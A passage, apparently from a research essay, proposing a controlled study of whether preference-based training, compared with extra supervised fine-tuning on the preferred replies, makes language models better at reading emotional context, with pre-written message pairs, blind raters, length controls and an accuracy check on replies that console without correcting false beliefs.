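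Researchers could test whether training causes any of these outcomes by randomly assigning users to the SFT checkpoint or the preference-trained checkpoint of the same model. If the two checkpoints differed only in preference training, and users of the preference-trained one were calmer a day later than users of the other, preference training would be the cause.

### A study that could answer the causal question

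Researchers should start with one base model and one SFT checkpoint, then train two copies of that checkpoint further. The first would get more SFT, using only the preferred reply from each comparison pair. The second would get preference-based training on the same pairs, including the rejected replies, with the same amount of computation. If only the second improved, it would have learned something from the comparisons that it could not learn from good examples alone. Xie and colleagues' experiment lacked this control, which would also remove the main doubt about the OLMo 2 result. Each version needs several training runs, because a single run can turn out unusually well or badly.

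The main result would be $S_{\text{pref}}-S_{\text{SFT}}$, the context sensitivity of the preference-trained copy minus that of the copy with extra SFT. It depends on four rates of comforting replies, and the researchers should publish all four.

Before training starts, researchers would write and publish several hundred pairs of messages, using Kwon's method of changing one earlier clause. For example, a tenant might say in one version that she has already seen an adviser and in the other that her hearing is in an hour, with both versions ending "I've been crying all morning." Some pairs would state the need and others would imply it, and a third version of each message would leave it unclear. Fixing the messages in advance would prevent anyone from later choosing only those that gave flattering results. Each model would answer every message perhaps ten times to average out random variation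 in its replies, although extra replies can't make up for too few messages.

Published pairs can't show how a reply feels to the person who needs it, so the study would also recruit people with a current problem. Before reading a reply, they would privately write down what they wanted. Afterwards they would say whether they had got it, without knowing which model had answered. Experts, who also wouldn't know which model had answered, would record whether each reply offered comfort, gave advice, asked a question or endorsed the user's account. Chi and colleagues used both expert and lay raters, but none of the raters had written the posts.

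Length and format need a separate check. The models could answer once freely and once in plain paragraphs of at most 80 words. If the preference-trained model's advantage disappeared under these limits, it probably came from the length or format of its replies. However, 80 words may also be too few for a tenant who needs a lot of information.

The scoring must include accuracy. Some messages would contain a false belief, such as that missing the hearing makes no difference, and a reply that consoled the tenant without correcting it would count as an error. Ibrahim and colleagues have tested accuracy this way in models trained to be warm, but only with SFT, so the test still needs to be run with preference-based training.

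If preference-based training raised the odds of a comforting reply by the same factor in both groups, it would have taught the model warmth. If $S$ rose and accuracy held steady, training would have improved the model's reading of emotional context. Researchers should also give the test to a base model with a few sample conversations in its prompt, because if it matched the trained model, most of the ability would come from pretraining.

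A single run would cover one base model and one set of comparisons, so the researchers should repeat the study with other models and with comparisons from different kinds of raters, such as bystanders and the users themselves. A university group could start with a 7-billion-parameter model, using Olmo 3's public data and code.
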